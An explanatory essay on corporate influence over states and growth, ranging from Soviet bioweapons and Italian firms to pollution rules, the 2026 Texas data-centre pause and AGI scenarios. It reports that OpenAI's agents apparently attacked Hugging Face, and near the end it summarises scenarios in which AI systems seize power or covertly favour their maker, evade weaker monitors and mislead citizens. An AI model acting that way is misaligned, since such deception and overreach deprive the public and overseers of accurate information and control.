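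In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) shows that most of the victims were living or working in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory at the time.

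The Soviet government ran its biological weapons programme for military reasons, and no company had lobbied for it or stood to profit from it. The programme kept growing after the United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969. A state that stops alone, like a company that does, therefore risks falling behind rivals that continue, although the United States lost little because it still had nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to catch violations, and biotechnology companies later helped to weaken a plan to verify compliance.

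The comparison is limited because Soviet scientists set out to make weapons, whereas AI companies mostly want to sell useful products. It is most relevant to secrecy. Relatives of the dead in Sverdlovsk had no free press or independent court to turn to. In the 2026 attack, Hugging Face announced the break-in within days, before OpenAI had found that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face was independent and free to speak, and journalists were free to report what it said. If a secret government programme had done the same damage to another government agency, the public might have learned of it much later or not at all.

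This counts against handing AI development to an unaccountable state, but not against giving a democratic government power to inspect companies and halt a dangerous project. The Soviet Union was developer, inspector and judge at once. Under the FRONTIER Act, private companies would still build the models and could challenge the commerce secretary's orders in court.

### Who could stop a dangerous project in time

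Companies in the United States and Europe still decide when to train models and when to pause, mainly because no law gives those decisions to anyone else, and they have not had to fight off a government that tried to take them. Governments have kept more control over chips and over what companies may sell, and the American government has already used that control against Anthropic. It is unclear whether the American government would halt a leading company's training while a Chinese competitor continued, because no one has had to make that choice yet.

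A power to halt training would also depend on timely information. House Democrats have asked five developers to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, but detection can be slow. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Even an immediate call to the commerce secretary would have come a week after the attack ended. To act sooner, the government would need inspectors who could watch the tests as they ran. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside the companies could provide this if the evaluators had to report to the government as well as to the companies.

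## What corporate influence over the state does to economic growth

Large firms can make an economy grow faster, but they often also influence the government, which can slow growth. A manufacturer that spends 100 million dollars designing an engine has to recover 100 dollars per engine if it sells a million, but only 10 dollars if it sells ten million. The larger manufacturer also has more reason to do research, because an improvement that saves a dollar per engine saves it ten times as much in total. When workers and capital move to such a firm from less efficient ones, the economy produces more.

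Corporate influence starts to harm growth when a firm finds it cheaper to defend its position through politics than to improve its products. The firm may seek rules that keep competitors out, contracts it would not otherwise have won, or lower taxes, which can leave the government with less to spend on the roads, schools and courts that other businesses need. Much long-run growth depends on better firms replacing worse ones, a process economists call "creative destruction," after Joseph Schumpeter. A firm that is about to be replaced has a strong incentive to seek protection.

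### Italian firms that employ politicians

Local politicians in Italy can keep a job in a private company while they hold office. Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2023), in *Connecting to Power*, used this to measure political influence directly. They counted a firm as connected in any year it employed at least one local politician, and combined employment records for 1993 to 2014 with company accounts, patents and election results. Local politicians are useful to firms because Italian municipalities, provinces and regions issue permits and administer most of the bureaucracy.

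According to *Connecting to Power* (2018), the working-paper version of the study, only about 4.5 per cent of firms in the average industry were connected, but they accounted for a third of employment. Among firms with more than 100 workers, 45 per cent were connected. In 63 per cent of cases, a firm's first connection came through someone who already worked there, so many connected firms had not sought out a politician.

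Akcigit and colleagues then ranked the 20 largest firms in each market. The leader employed the most politicians and filed the fewest patents per 100 white-collar workers, a pattern they call the leadership paradox. The patent finding is less striking than it sounds, because large American firms also innovate less for their size, and a leader with few patents per employee may still have more in total than its rivals.

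Markets with more connected firms were also less dynamic. Where the share of connected firms was 10 percentage points higher, employment growth was about 1 percentage point lower, the entry rate of new firms was 0.3 points lower, and labour productivity was about 12 per cent lower. These are correlations, and causation could run the other way. A declining industry attracts few start-ups, which leaves it with older and larger firms that are more likely to employ a politician.

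To better isolate the effect of political connections, Akcigit and colleagues looked at local elections that one side had barely won. If a party wins by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent, bad weather could have changed the result, so firms that employ its politicians should be much like firms that employ the losers. The two groups had grown at similar rates before the vote. In the following year, employment grew about 4 percentage points faster at firms on the winning side, but productivity growth did not differ significantly.

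This is good evidence that political power helps a firm expand, though part of the gap may come from the losing firms doing unusually badly. The result on productivity is much less certain, because the margin of error runs from growth about 7 points slower to almost 5 points faster, and a single year is too short for most research to affect productivity.

Microeconomic Insights' *Connecting to power*, a summary by the same economists, gives rough estimates for the whole Italian economy. Bureaucracy and regulation cost it 4 per cent of output. Connections help some firms get round these obstacles, which raises output by 1.2 per cent. But new firms still face the full burden, so fewer of them challenge the incumbents, and the loss of innovation lowers the present value of output by 3 per cent. (Present value adds up current and future output, with less weight on later years.)

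Even a small loss of growth can outweigh an immediate gain. Suppose that connections raise output by 1.2 per cent at once but reduce growth from 1 per cent a year to 0.9 per cent. The economy would be ahead for about 12 years, then fall further and further behind.

Political connections were more common in industries with heavy bureaucracy, but not in industries that sold more to the government. This suggests that firms valued politicians more for help with procedures than for public contracts. If so, simpler permits would give every firm the advantage that connected firms now have, and firms would have less reason to hire politicians.

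### Rising markups and superstar firms

No comparable study covers political connections across the whole American economy, and the debate there has centred on markups. A markup is the percentage by which a product's price exceeds its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimates that the average markup of publicly traded American firms rose from 21 per cent in 1980 to 61 per cent in 2016. The median markup did not change. The average rose because the highest markups increased sharply and high-markup firms gained market share. Profits also rose, from about 1 to 8 per cent of sales, so higher overheads cannot fully explain the rise in markups.

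Company accounts do not show marginal cost, so De Loecker and colleagues inferred it. They divided a firm's sales by its "cost of goods sold", which covers direct costs such as materials and factory wages, and multiplied the result by an elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1 per cent more of these inputs. For a firm with sales of 150 million dollars, costs of 100 million and an elasticity of 0.85, price is 1.275 times marginal cost, a markup of 27.5 per cent. The estimated markup therefore depends on which costs accountants include and which firms are in the data.

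The most serious challenge concerns the choice of firms. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment on the article, found that the original code had dropped 27 per cent of the observations under restrictions the article did not mention. About two thirds of these came from firms that had not reported their overheads separately, which at times included Ford, Delta Air Lines and Citigroup. These firms tended to have lower markups, and the difference grew over time. When Benkard and colleagues restored the missing observations and excluded finance and insurance, the average markup rose only from just below 30 per cent in the mid-1980s to about 35 per cent in 2016.

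Excluding finance makes a large difference to estimated markups because a lender's sales in the data include the interest it receives, but its costs usually leave out the interest it pays. Calculated this way, the mortgage company Fannie Mae had a markup of 2,130 per cent in 2016.

De Loecker and his co-authors replied that outliers in the pharmaceutical industry explained the new results. Benkard and colleagues then removed that industry and found much the same pattern, so the claim that the average markup tripled is unreliable. But both teams found that sales had moved towards firms with high markups. In the larger sample, existing firms' markups fell on average, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that weaker competition let firms in general raise prices.

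Other economists still think that market power has increased. Baker and Scott Morton point out that several studies using very different methods reached that conclusion. In *Rising Markups and the Role of Consumer Preferences*, Döpper, MacKay and colleagues (2022) used prices and quantities for more than 100 types of consumer product instead of company accounts. They found that markups rose by about 30 per cent between 2006 and 2019, but attributed this to lower marginal costs. If a firm learns to make soap more cheaply and keeps its price the same, its markup rises even though its customers pay no more.

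The economist David Autor and his colleagues gave a more favourable explanation of concentration in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020). They argued that technology and globalisation have made it easier for customers to switch to the most productive firms. These "superstars" grow at their rivals' expense even if nobody blocks competition. They found that productivity grew faster in industries that were becoming more concentrated. Workers' share of income also fell most in those industries, so not everyone gained equally from the growth. Network Law Review's *Rising Market Power*, which surveys studies of individual industries, likewise finds that technology explains most of the change over decades.

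A firm that reached the top by being efficient may still use politics to stay there. These markup estimates do not measure political influence, so they cannot show how often this happens. De Loecker and colleagues take no position on the causes, but mention new technology and weaker antitrust enforcement as possible ones. A high markup is a weaker warning sign than a leading firm keeping its market share while its productivity stagnates and new firms stop entering.

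### Company rule in the Congo and Costa Rica

Companies have also run whole districts. King Leopold II of Belgium obtained the Congo Free State as his personal colony in 1885 and granted private companies concessions to collect rubber there. In Costa Rica, the United Fruit Company, an American banana exporter, held a large land concession from 1899 to 1984. Economists have found opposite long-term effects in the two cases.

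Both studies compare places just inside the concession's border with places just outside it. Comparing the concession with the rest of the country would be misleading, because the company may have chosen the best land. Two villages 2 kilometres apart on opposite sides of the border, for example, can have the same soil, rainfall and distance to the coast. Any lasting difference across many such pairs probably comes from the concession.

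Researchers estimate how an outcome such as schooling changes with distance from the border on each side, then measure the gap between the two estimates at the border itself. In an invented example, if people just inside the concession average five years of schooling and people just outside average six, the concession reduced schooling by a year. The method fails if the border follows a natural divide, such as a change from fertile to poor soil. Both studies argue that their borders did not follow such divides.

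#### Rubber in the Congo

Lowes and Montero (2021), in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, found that people in the former rubber concessions in the north of the colony have significantly less education, less wealth and worse health than people just outside. Leopold gave up the colony in 1908, so the damage has lasted more than a century. *Blood Rubber* (2016), an earlier draft of the study, describes how the companies used violence to make people deliver fixed quotas of rubber, which became harder to meet as wild rubber grew scarce. The companies also used local chiefs to help enforce the system.

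The effect on local government has outlasted the companies. Lowes and Montero report that chiefs inside the former concessions still provide fewer public goods than chiefs outside them, and are more likely to have inherited their position and less likely to have been elected. People there are more trusting and more willing to share their income, perhaps because they have had to rely on one another.

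#### Bananas in Costa Rica

Méndez and Van Patten (2022), in *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development*, used Costa Rican censuses from 1973 to 2011 that record where each household lived. They found that living standards were higher inside the former United Fruit concession than just outside, and that the advantage persisted after the concession ended. Company documents suggest this was because United Fruit invested heavily in schools, hospitals and other local services, as its managers worried about attracting and keeping enough workers.

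#### Whether workers could leave

United Fruit's workers could go elsewhere, which limited its power to keep wages low as the main employer on its land, a position economists call monopsony. Suppose other farms pay 100 dollars a month. The company could match this in cash, or it could pay 80 dollars and spend 15 dollars per worker on a school and a clinic worth 25 dollars a month to each family. The second offer costs the company 95 dollars and is worth 105 to the worker, so both sides prefer it.

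If armed guards stop people from leaving, the company can pay 40 dollars and would build the clinic only if healthier workers each produced at least 15 dollars more. The Congo companies took labour by force, so they did not have to outbid anyone.

The study of United Fruit supports this explanation. Méndez and Van Patten found that, in Costa Rica, the company invested more when workers were more mobile. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, they add that a foreign company can have negative effects, both locally and nationally, where workers have difficulty moving. Natalia Ramondo (2020), who discussed the paper at a conference, stressed that workers also needed an attractive alternative.

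The two cases differ in other ways that may matter. Banana plants can be replanted, while the Congo companies were using up wild rubber and had less reason to invest in the future. Costa Rica was an independent country, whereas the Congo belonged to a king who profited from the rubber. Two cases are too few to show how much each difference contributed, but evidence from within Costa Rica makes it likely that mobility was part of the reason.

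Border comparisons also miss anything that affects both sides equally. If United Fruit made national politics more corrupt, families just outside its land would have suffered as much as families inside, so comparing them would not reveal the harm. The Congo study may similarly understate the harm, because Leopold's own agents forced people to collect rubber elsewhere in the colony. The border results therefore measure the effect of living under a company instead of next to one, and are much weaker evidence of the company's effect on the country as a whole.

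### State capacity and growth

A company's effect on the country depends partly on how well the state can tax and enforce rules. In *The Origins of State Capacity* (2009), the economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson argue that fiscal capacity, the ability to raise taxes, and legal capacity, the ability to enforce contracts and protect property, each make the other more valuable. Better courts allow more trade and lending, which gives the government more to tax. A government that can tax effectively gains more when the whole economy grows, so it has more reason to pay for good courts.

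Their comparisons between countries fit this argument, since richer countries tend to have more of both. In a later article, *Why Do Developing Countries Tax So Little?* (2014), they put typical tax revenue at 10 to 20 per cent of GDP in poor countries and about 40 per cent in rich ones. This correlation does not prove that state capacity causes growth, because wealth can also build state capacity. A rich country can more easily afford tax inspectors and judges, and many of its citizens work for large employers whose records make taxes easier to collect.

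The theory still explains how corporate influence can do damage without keeping out competitors. Suppose a mining company provides a fifth of a government's revenue and uses this position to halve its tax bill. The government loses 10 per cent of its revenue. If it responds by closing rural courts, small traders can no longer enforce their contracts, so they stop selling on credit. The mine is unaffected because its contracts let it take disputes to arbitration abroad. A business that can buy substitutes for public services has little reason to defend them.

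A strong state is not enough on its own. The Congo Free State's coercive power helped make forced labour possible, and a government that enforces a monopoly efficiently will do more harm than one that enforces it badly. More regulation is also not the same as more state capacity. Italy had many procedures, but Microeconomic Insights reports that the negative relationship between political connections and business dynamism was strongest in heavily regulated industries and in regions with weak institutions.

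### When corporate power helps growth

A powerful firm is most likely to help growth where new firms can challenge it and its workers can take other jobs. It then has to keep improving to hold its position and share some of the gains to keep its staff. Political influence is most dangerous when a firm uses it to remove these pressures, since the firm can then stay dominant without becoming more productive. A firm that only uses its influence to get its own permits faster may do some good at first, but the Italian estimates suggest that the gain can turn into a loss if its competitors still face the delays.

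These conditions matter more than a company's size. A large exporter that faces foreign competitors may have less power to hold back growth than a small company with the only licence to run a port.

The plantation studies apply most directly to companies that control land and need many local workers, such as mines and large farms. Such arrangements are still common. Van Patten and Méndez-Chacón (2020) cite an estimate that developing countries had granted foreigners concessions over more than 64 million acres, an area slightly larger than the United Kingdom. But a farm that uses machines instead of labourers has less reason to build schools, even if everyone nearby is free to leave. Debt or a visa valid for only one job can also tie workers to an employer without violence.

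The findings are a poor guide to companies whose power is mainly over their customers. A software supplier may treat its engineers well because they can easily find other work, yet still overcharge a hospital that cannot move its records. By analogy with Costa Rica, the hospital would get better treatment if it could switch suppliers easily, but neither plantation study tested this.

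## What weak public institutions cost the environment

Workers and customers can sometimes leave a company that treats them badly, but people living downwind of its chimneys never chose to deal with it, so they have no labor or purchases to withdraw. Because pollution is an externality, a factory owner who cleans up pays the full cost while other people get most of the benefit, and may lose customers to a rival who keeps polluting and charges less.

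A polluter's neighbours could sue or pay for a filter themselves, but Olson showed that large groups often fail to act on a common interest. Unless there are few neighbours or the cleaner method is cheaper, pollution falls only if a public authority can set a limit or a price and enforce it. A weak authority may fail to pass the rule or to enforce it, and researchers have tried to measure both failures.

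### Why American factories became cleaner

Between 1990 and 2008, American factories cut their emissions of the most common air pollutants by 60 per cent, even though they produced much more. Regulation may explain the fall, but dirty production might also have moved to countries such as China and Mexico, or more efficient factories might have used less fuel. Shapiro and Walker (2018), in *Why is Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing Declining?*, tried to separate these explanations.

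Total pollution depends on how much factories produce, what mix of products they make, and how much pollution each product causes. Shapiro and Walker matched emissions to 1,440 products. They calculated that emissions of nitrogen oxides, gases from burning fuel that contribute to smog, would have risen by 20 to 30 per cent if every product had stayed as dirty as it was in 1990. Emissions instead fell by almost half, so pollution per unit of output must have fallen by around 60 per cent. The mix of products hardly changed, whereas it would have become cleaner if dirty industries had moved abroad on a large scale.

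To find out why each product became cleaner, Shapiro and Walker built a model in which firms can either spend money on cutting pollution or pay a tax on it. The United States has no such tax on nitrogen oxides, so they calculated the tax that would have led firms to behave as they did. This implied tax, which combines the effects of hundreds of overlapping federal, state and local rules, roughly doubled between 1990 and 2008.

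Shapiro and Walker then simulated the period again, changing one factor at a time. Foreign competition alone would have left nitrogen oxide emissions only about 5 per cent lower in 2008, and changes in the competitiveness of American factories would have made almost no difference. Regulation alone produced most of the fall, 75 per cent or more according to the 2015 version of the paper. Productivity mattered less than one might expect because the workers and machines a factory no longer needs are used to make other things, which also causes pollution.

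This method infers the implied tax from what firms did, so anything else that led them to cut pollution would look like stricter regulation. Shapiro and Walker therefore checked it against a known change in the rules, a programme that from 2003 required power plants and large factories in eastern states to hold tradable permits for nitrogen oxides. In the industries and states covered, the implied tax rose by about 230 per cent relative to what it would otherwise have been, and it had shown no unusual rise before the programme began.

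They also applied the method to carbon dioxide, which hardly any American rules limited at the time. The implied tax on it fell by about 4 per cent, and factories' emissions of it changed little. The same factories, with the same foreign competition and productivity growth, made large cuts only in the pollutants that the government regulated. Cheaper scrubbers, which remove some pollutants from exhaust but not carbon dioxide, could explain part of the difference, though firms have little reason to buy even cheap ones unless they are required to.

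The study covers manufacturing in a rich country with thousands of inspectors and working courts. The same law might achieve much less in a country that could not enforce it.

### The price of a bill that failed

Congress came close to limiting carbon dioxide soon afterwards. The Waxman-Markey bill of 2009 would have cut American greenhouse gas emissions from their 2005 level by 17 per cent by 2020 and by about 80 per cent by 2050. It relied mainly on cap-and-trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but its supporters were a handful of votes short in the Senate and gave up in 2010. Companies spent more than 700 million dollars lobbying on it, about 14 per cent of all lobbying spending in the United States in 2009 and 2010.

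The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated how much difference this made. They first needed to find out which companies expected to gain or lose from the bill, without relying on the companies' own claims. As Meng explains in *Political lobbying and climate policy*, they used a prediction market, where people bet on whether the bill would become law. Suppose the price of a bet that pays 1 dollar rises from 40 to 50 cents, meaning traders think the bill's chance of passing has risen by 10 percentage points. If an oil company's shares fall by 1 per cent relative to the market at the same moment, investors expect the bill to cost the company about 10 per cent of its value.

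Meng and Rode then compared these gains and losses with what each company spent on lobbying and fitted a model in which companies compete to influence the result. Companies that expected to lose spent no more on lobbying than those that expected to gain, but they lobbied more effectively. According to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, lobbying reduced the bill's chance of passing from 55 to 42 per cent.

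Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds*, reports that Meng and Rode valued the global climate damage the bill would have prevented at 467 billion dollars. Multiplying that by the 13 percentage points gives about 61 billion, which they report as 60 billion. That is roughly 85 dollars of expected damage for each dollar that companies on both sides spent.

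The 60 billion is an expected cost, based on how much lobbying reduced the bill's chance of passing. Even with no lobbying, the bill would have had a 45 per cent chance of failing. Meng mentions other obstacles, such as the death of Senator Ted Kennedy, which cost the Democrats their filibuster-proof majority, and President Obama's decision to put health care first. The figure also counts only the climate damage the bill would have prevented. Companies and their customers would have had to pay for the cuts in emissions, so the net loss to society was smaller.

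In another study of lobbying on American energy policies, Kang found that lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by an average of only 0.05 percentage points. At that rate, the expected damage from lobbying on Waxman-Markey would be about $230 million instead of $60 billion. The two results can be consistent, because Kang averaged over many policies, while Waxman-Markey attracted more lobbying money than any other policy between 2000 and 2016. But both depend on a model of how lobbying works. It is safer to treat the $60 billion as a rough figure for one unusually contested bill than as a guide to what lobbying usually costs.

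Meng and Rode suggest giving some of the permits free to companies that would otherwise fight the bill. A company that expects to lose $100 million but receives free permits worth $80 million would lose only $20 million, so it has less reason to fight. The cap does not change, so emissions fall as much as before, but the public loses the money it could have raised by selling those permits. Companies would also learn that they can gain free permits by opposing a bill. Meng and Rode accept that the idea could be unpopular and have unintended political effects.

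### When the polluter is the government

Regulators have to enforce environmental rules against some polluters that governments own. Most large American water utilities are public, as are many hospitals and some power plants. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private facilities of these kinds, using data on about 3,100 power plants and 1,000 hospitals subject to the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and nearly 4,300 water utilities subject to the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Konisky and Teodoro chose these facilities because the public and private ones are similar. A public hospital, for example, does much the same work as a private one. They also allowed for differences such as size, local poverty and past violations.

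| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking clean air rules | 9 per cent more likely |
| Serious ("high-priority") clean air violations | 20 per cent more likely |
| Drinking water violations that threaten health | 14 per cent more |
| Failures to test water or report the results | 29 per cent more |
| Any sanction after a clean air violation | 1 per cent less likely (not statistically significant) |
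| A fine after a clean air violation | 20 per cent less likely |
| Formal action after a drinking water violation | 3 per cent less likely (not statistically significant) |

These differences are small in absolute terms. In a typical year about 11 per cent of the power plants and hospitals broke clean air rules, and public ownership added roughly 1 percentage point to a facility's chance of doing so. Each public water utility had about one extra health violation every 50 years. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of facility under the Clean Air Act, public ones still broke the rules more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

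Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that public ownership makes a polluter behave better. Konisky and Teodoro attribute them to the different pressures on public and private operators. A private company can often pass the cost of a filter on to its customers, while the manager of a city water utility has to ask politicians for higher rates. Fining a city takes money from the residents the regulator is supposed to protect, rather than from shareholders. Regulators also can't threaten to close a town's only water supply, as they can with a private plant.

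Public agencies also have powerful political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court and administrative decisions over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam. It then got Congress to exempt the dam.

Konisky warned in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) against treating this finding as an argument for privatisation, because privatisation can bring other problems, such as a loss of accountability. He suggested that public agencies could also get stronger incentives and more help to comply.

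The findings and the evidence on lobbying together suggest that a regulator's independence from the polluter matters more than who owns the plant. An oil company can press Congress through its lobbyists, and a city utility can press a state regulator through the mayor. Selling the utility would replace pressure from the mayor with pressure from lobbyists. A regulator can resist both more easily if neither the company nor the mayor can cut its budget or dismiss its inspectors. It could also order a city to spend money on repairs instead of fining it, which would benefit the people who drink the water.

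This is an inference, since neither study measured independence. A direct test would compare public plants whose regulator answers to the same government with those whose regulator answers to a different one. Konisky and Teodoro broke their results down by level of government, but the findings on penalties were mixed, probably because some of the groups were small.

### Institutions in climate scenarios

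Evidence about past rules cannot show how much institutions will matter over a century, so climate researchers use scenarios. The most widely used are the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five stories by an international group of researchers about how the world might develop up to 2100. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses them in its reports. Each pathway has figures for population and income but describes institutions only in words.

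| Pathway | What it assumes about institutions | Cutting emissions | Adapting to climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, Sustainability | Effective at home and internationally | Easier | Easier |
| SSP2, Middle of the Road | Uneven, with modest success | Moderate | Moderate |
| SSP3, Regional Rivalry | Weak internationally; national governments put security first | Hard | Hard |
| SSP4, Inequality | Work well for political and business elites, badly for everyone else | Easier | Hard |
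| SSP5, Fossil-fuelled Development | Increasingly effective, with a focus on competitive markets | Hard | Easier |

All of this is assumed, including the idea that international institutions will be weak if countries turn against one another, which the researchers wrote into SSP3. Modellers then calculate what would follow. For example, none of their models could limit warming to about 2 degrees in SSP3. That result partly reflects the assumption that rival countries would cooperate late and reluctantly.

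SSP5 best illustrates why stronger institutions may not be enough. Its governments are capable and its people are rich and well educated, but without new climate policies it leads to about 5 degrees of warming by 2100, compared with 3 to 3.5 degrees in SSP1. Its governments use their abilities to promote growth based on fossil fuels. Under Hanson and Sigman's definition, a state can have a high capacity to reach its goals even if those goals are not good. SSP4 is closer to regulatory capture because its institutions function but serve a minority.

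Andrijevic, Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues (2020), in *Governance in socioeconomic pathways and its role for future adaptive capacity*, added projections of governance to the pathways. They estimated how the quality of governance in different countries had varied with income and education, then applied that relationship to each pathway's figures for income and education. In SSP3, 30 per cent of the world's people, about 3 billion out of 10 billion, would still live in countries with weak governance in 2050. In SSP1, weak governance would almost have disappeared by then.

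The relationship between governance, income and education comes from real data, but the contrast between 30 per cent and almost none is mainly due to the pathways, because SSP1 has poor countries progressing much faster than SSP3 does. The projection also depends on that relationship continuing, although some countries have become rich without becoming well governed. Andrijevic and colleagues were mainly interested in how well countries could adapt to climate change, so their work does not show that better governance would reduce emissions. They also found that adaptation has limits after mid-century even in the optimistic pathways.

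The Global Scenario Group, which the Tellus Institute and the Stockholm Environment Institute set up in 1995, produced an older set of scenarios that deals more directly with who holds power. In "Market Forces", open markets and competing companies drive development, and governments leave most environmental problems to growth and new technology. In "Fortress World", environmental and social crises grow out of control, and elites use force to protect themselves and the remaining natural resources while most people live in poverty outside. In "Great Transition", people come to care more about quality of life, solidarity and nature than about consumption, and they build new institutions that reflect these values.

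In the Market Forces scenario, public authority is too weak to restrain polluters. In Fortress World, authority is strong but serves the few, so it can guard a forest or a reservoir without protecting the health of the people it excludes. The group thought that Market Forces could lead to Fortress World if markets failed to prevent a crisis. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, so they cannot show how likely such a crisis is.

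The group also described "Policy Reform", in which governments pursue ambitious environmental goals without any deep change in values, but it doubted that they would find the political will. American factories offer some evidence that ordinary reform can work. Their pollution fell by 60 per cent while output grew, and people did not have to give up consumer goods. But the reform that would have limited carbon dioxide never passed, which fits the group's doubts.

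### The Texas data-centre pause

In August 2026 Texas became a test of how far a government would restrain an industry it had worked hard to attract. Data centres, the large computer warehouses behind AI and other online services, need a great deal of electricity and often water for cooling. A new one can strain the grid and the local water supply without its owner paying the full cost. According to *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026), more than 1,800 projects were waiting to connect to the main Texas grid and had asked for 474 gigawatts, about 90 per cent of it for data centres. The highest demand the grid had ever met was 91 gigawatts, in July.

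On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause in new data-centre connections until state regulators had audited the projects. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) lists what companies must disclose before they can connect, including their owners, their public funding and tax breaks, their expected power and water use, and their plans for handling noise and traffic.

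The threat of exclusion matters because most companies had ignored a survey that carried no penalty for silence. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that the state's utility regulator had asked 377 data-centre companies about their water and power use, and only 28 replied. A regulator that cannot make companies answer has to write its rules without knowing how much water the companies use.

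Lindblom's argument about investment implies that Texas would have been more cautious about pausing data centre connections. Less than a year earlier Abbott had called the state the epicentre of AI, and data centres there receive about 1 billion dollars a year in tax breaks, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. But Texas has requests for five times its record demand, so losing some investors would do it little harm. Data centres had also become unpopular across the political spectrum, which made leaving them alone politically risky.

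The order immediately led the grid operator to postpone a study that would have determined how much power it could give the first group of large projects. The industry did not publicly resist, and its trade association said it hoped the audit would separate responsible companies from the rest. The pause was still in force in mid-August. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) warned lenders to prepare for delays with no fixed end.

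The pause may not apply in about 50 Texas counties outside the main grid's territory, or to data centres that generate all their own power. A company could therefore avoid it by installing gas turbines on its own site, which IBTimes UK notes could bring them close to rural communities. The grid would be safer and other customers' bills might be lower, but people living near the turbines would breathe the exhaust. Unless the state also limits the turbines' emissions, the order may replace harm to grid customers with harm to those residents.

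Critics wanted the legislature to act. Sid Miller, the state's agriculture commissioner, said that Texans needed "laws with teeth" instead of another press release. A governor can quickly withdraw an order, but repealing a law takes a vote. Before Abbott's order, a 2025 law had already led regulators to prepare for the growth in demand. The audit mainly makes companies disclose their plans. Regulators will face a harder decision if a company discloses everything but wants to draw heavily on the water supply of a city like Corpus Christi, which has had severe droughts.

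## Long-run scenarios and whether the outcome could be reversed

The governor of Texas could end the pause on new data centres with another order. If advanced AI allowed one company or government to dominate everyone else, that dominance would probably be much harder to undo. Nobody has data on such a future, so researchers explore it through scenarios, as others do for climate change.

A scenario is a consistent story built on assumptions its writer has chosen. The writer makes no claim about how likely those assumptions are, so if companies take control in two scenarios out of ten, that doesn't mean they have a 20 per cent chance of doing so. Scenarios are useful because they show which assumptions lead to which outcome, and readers can then ask whether those assumptions are plausible.

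### Three sets of scenarios

In 2021 Bremmer described three futures that depend on how far governments assert themselves and on what technology companies want. He divided the companies into globalists, which want governments to leave them alone so that they can sell everywhere; nationalists, which serve their home state; and techno-utopians, whose founders hope to take over the state's work. GZERO Media's *The next great game*, a report on a speech he gave that year, says that whichever type does best over the next decade will decide how companies and governments share power. By 2025 Bremmer thought that "national champions" such as Microsoft and Palantir were thriving, while trade barriers had disrupted the business models of globalists such as Apple.

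RAND, a non-profit research organisation, published a larger set of scenarios in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025). In these scenarios, either one actor leads the development of AGI or several race to develop it, and AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development stops. The team wrote a story for each of the eight combinations. They tested their ideas in 26 interviews with AI researchers and experts on geopolitics, and chose the futures that would matter most, even if they were unlikely.

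The third example is a single story by 80,000 Hours about a fictional company called Apex AI.

| Set | Scenario | What happens | Who ends up in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technopolar futures, 2021 | Global digital order | Companies run digital space as one system | Companies, at least online |
| | Technological cold war | Governments divide digital space between them | States |
| | Decline of the state | Companies take over public services | Companies |
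| RAND, 2025 | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Many developers succeed, and allies keep chips from rivals | The United States and its allies |
| | Cold War 2 | Two rivals build equally good AGI | The United States and China |
| | The Wild Frontier | AGI is cheap and spreads to everyone | Nobody |
| | The Corked Bottle | An accident leads to a treaty, which both great powers evade | States, uneasily |
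| | The New '90s | Washington directs development with American companies | The US government |
| | Authoritarian Advantage | AGI suits central control | China gains most |
| | The AGI Coup | A few companies rush, and their safeguards fail | The AI systems |
| | Mushroom Cloud Computing | China fears falling behind for good and may use force | Undecided, with a risk of war |
| 80,000 Hours | Apex AI | A company gains control of a government project from inside | Executives of two companies |

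None of RAND's eight futures ends with a company in control, partly because RAND categorizes them by what happens to the United States and its adversaries. A company could end up in control only where both lose, which happens in two of the futures. In one, power spreads too widely for anyone to hold it, and in the other, *The AGI Coup*, the AI systems take it. *The AGI Coup* begins with a few companies dominating the market for AGI, and it could end in company rule if their systems obeyed them instead of pursuing their own goals. RAND's set is therefore no evidence that company rule is unlikely. An earlier RAND set, which Pavel and colleagues published in 2023, did include a future in which American companies lead, but it looked much like the present, with a government that regulates little and buys what the companies invent.

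### The Apex AI story

In 2029 Apex AI builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Progress then becomes very fast because AI is improving AI. Competitors, including some in China, reach the same point within months. The US government fears that China will use its industrial strength to pull ahead, so it brings all American AI development into a secret programme called Project Fortress, under a council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats. It also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

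By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes and unemployment is rising. The council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers, while the public can use only limited versions of the technology. Apex wants to merge with a competitor, Paradox AI, which would give the merged company 60 per cent of the computing power behind American AI. The president proposes to block the merger, but drops the idea when the council's economic models predict that China would then overtake the United States and the economy would collapse. All the council's AI systems run on Apex's designs and subtly favour Apex, but less advanced models cannot detect this. Citizens who ask their AI advisers, most of which also come from Apex or Paradox, are told that the merger is in the national interest.

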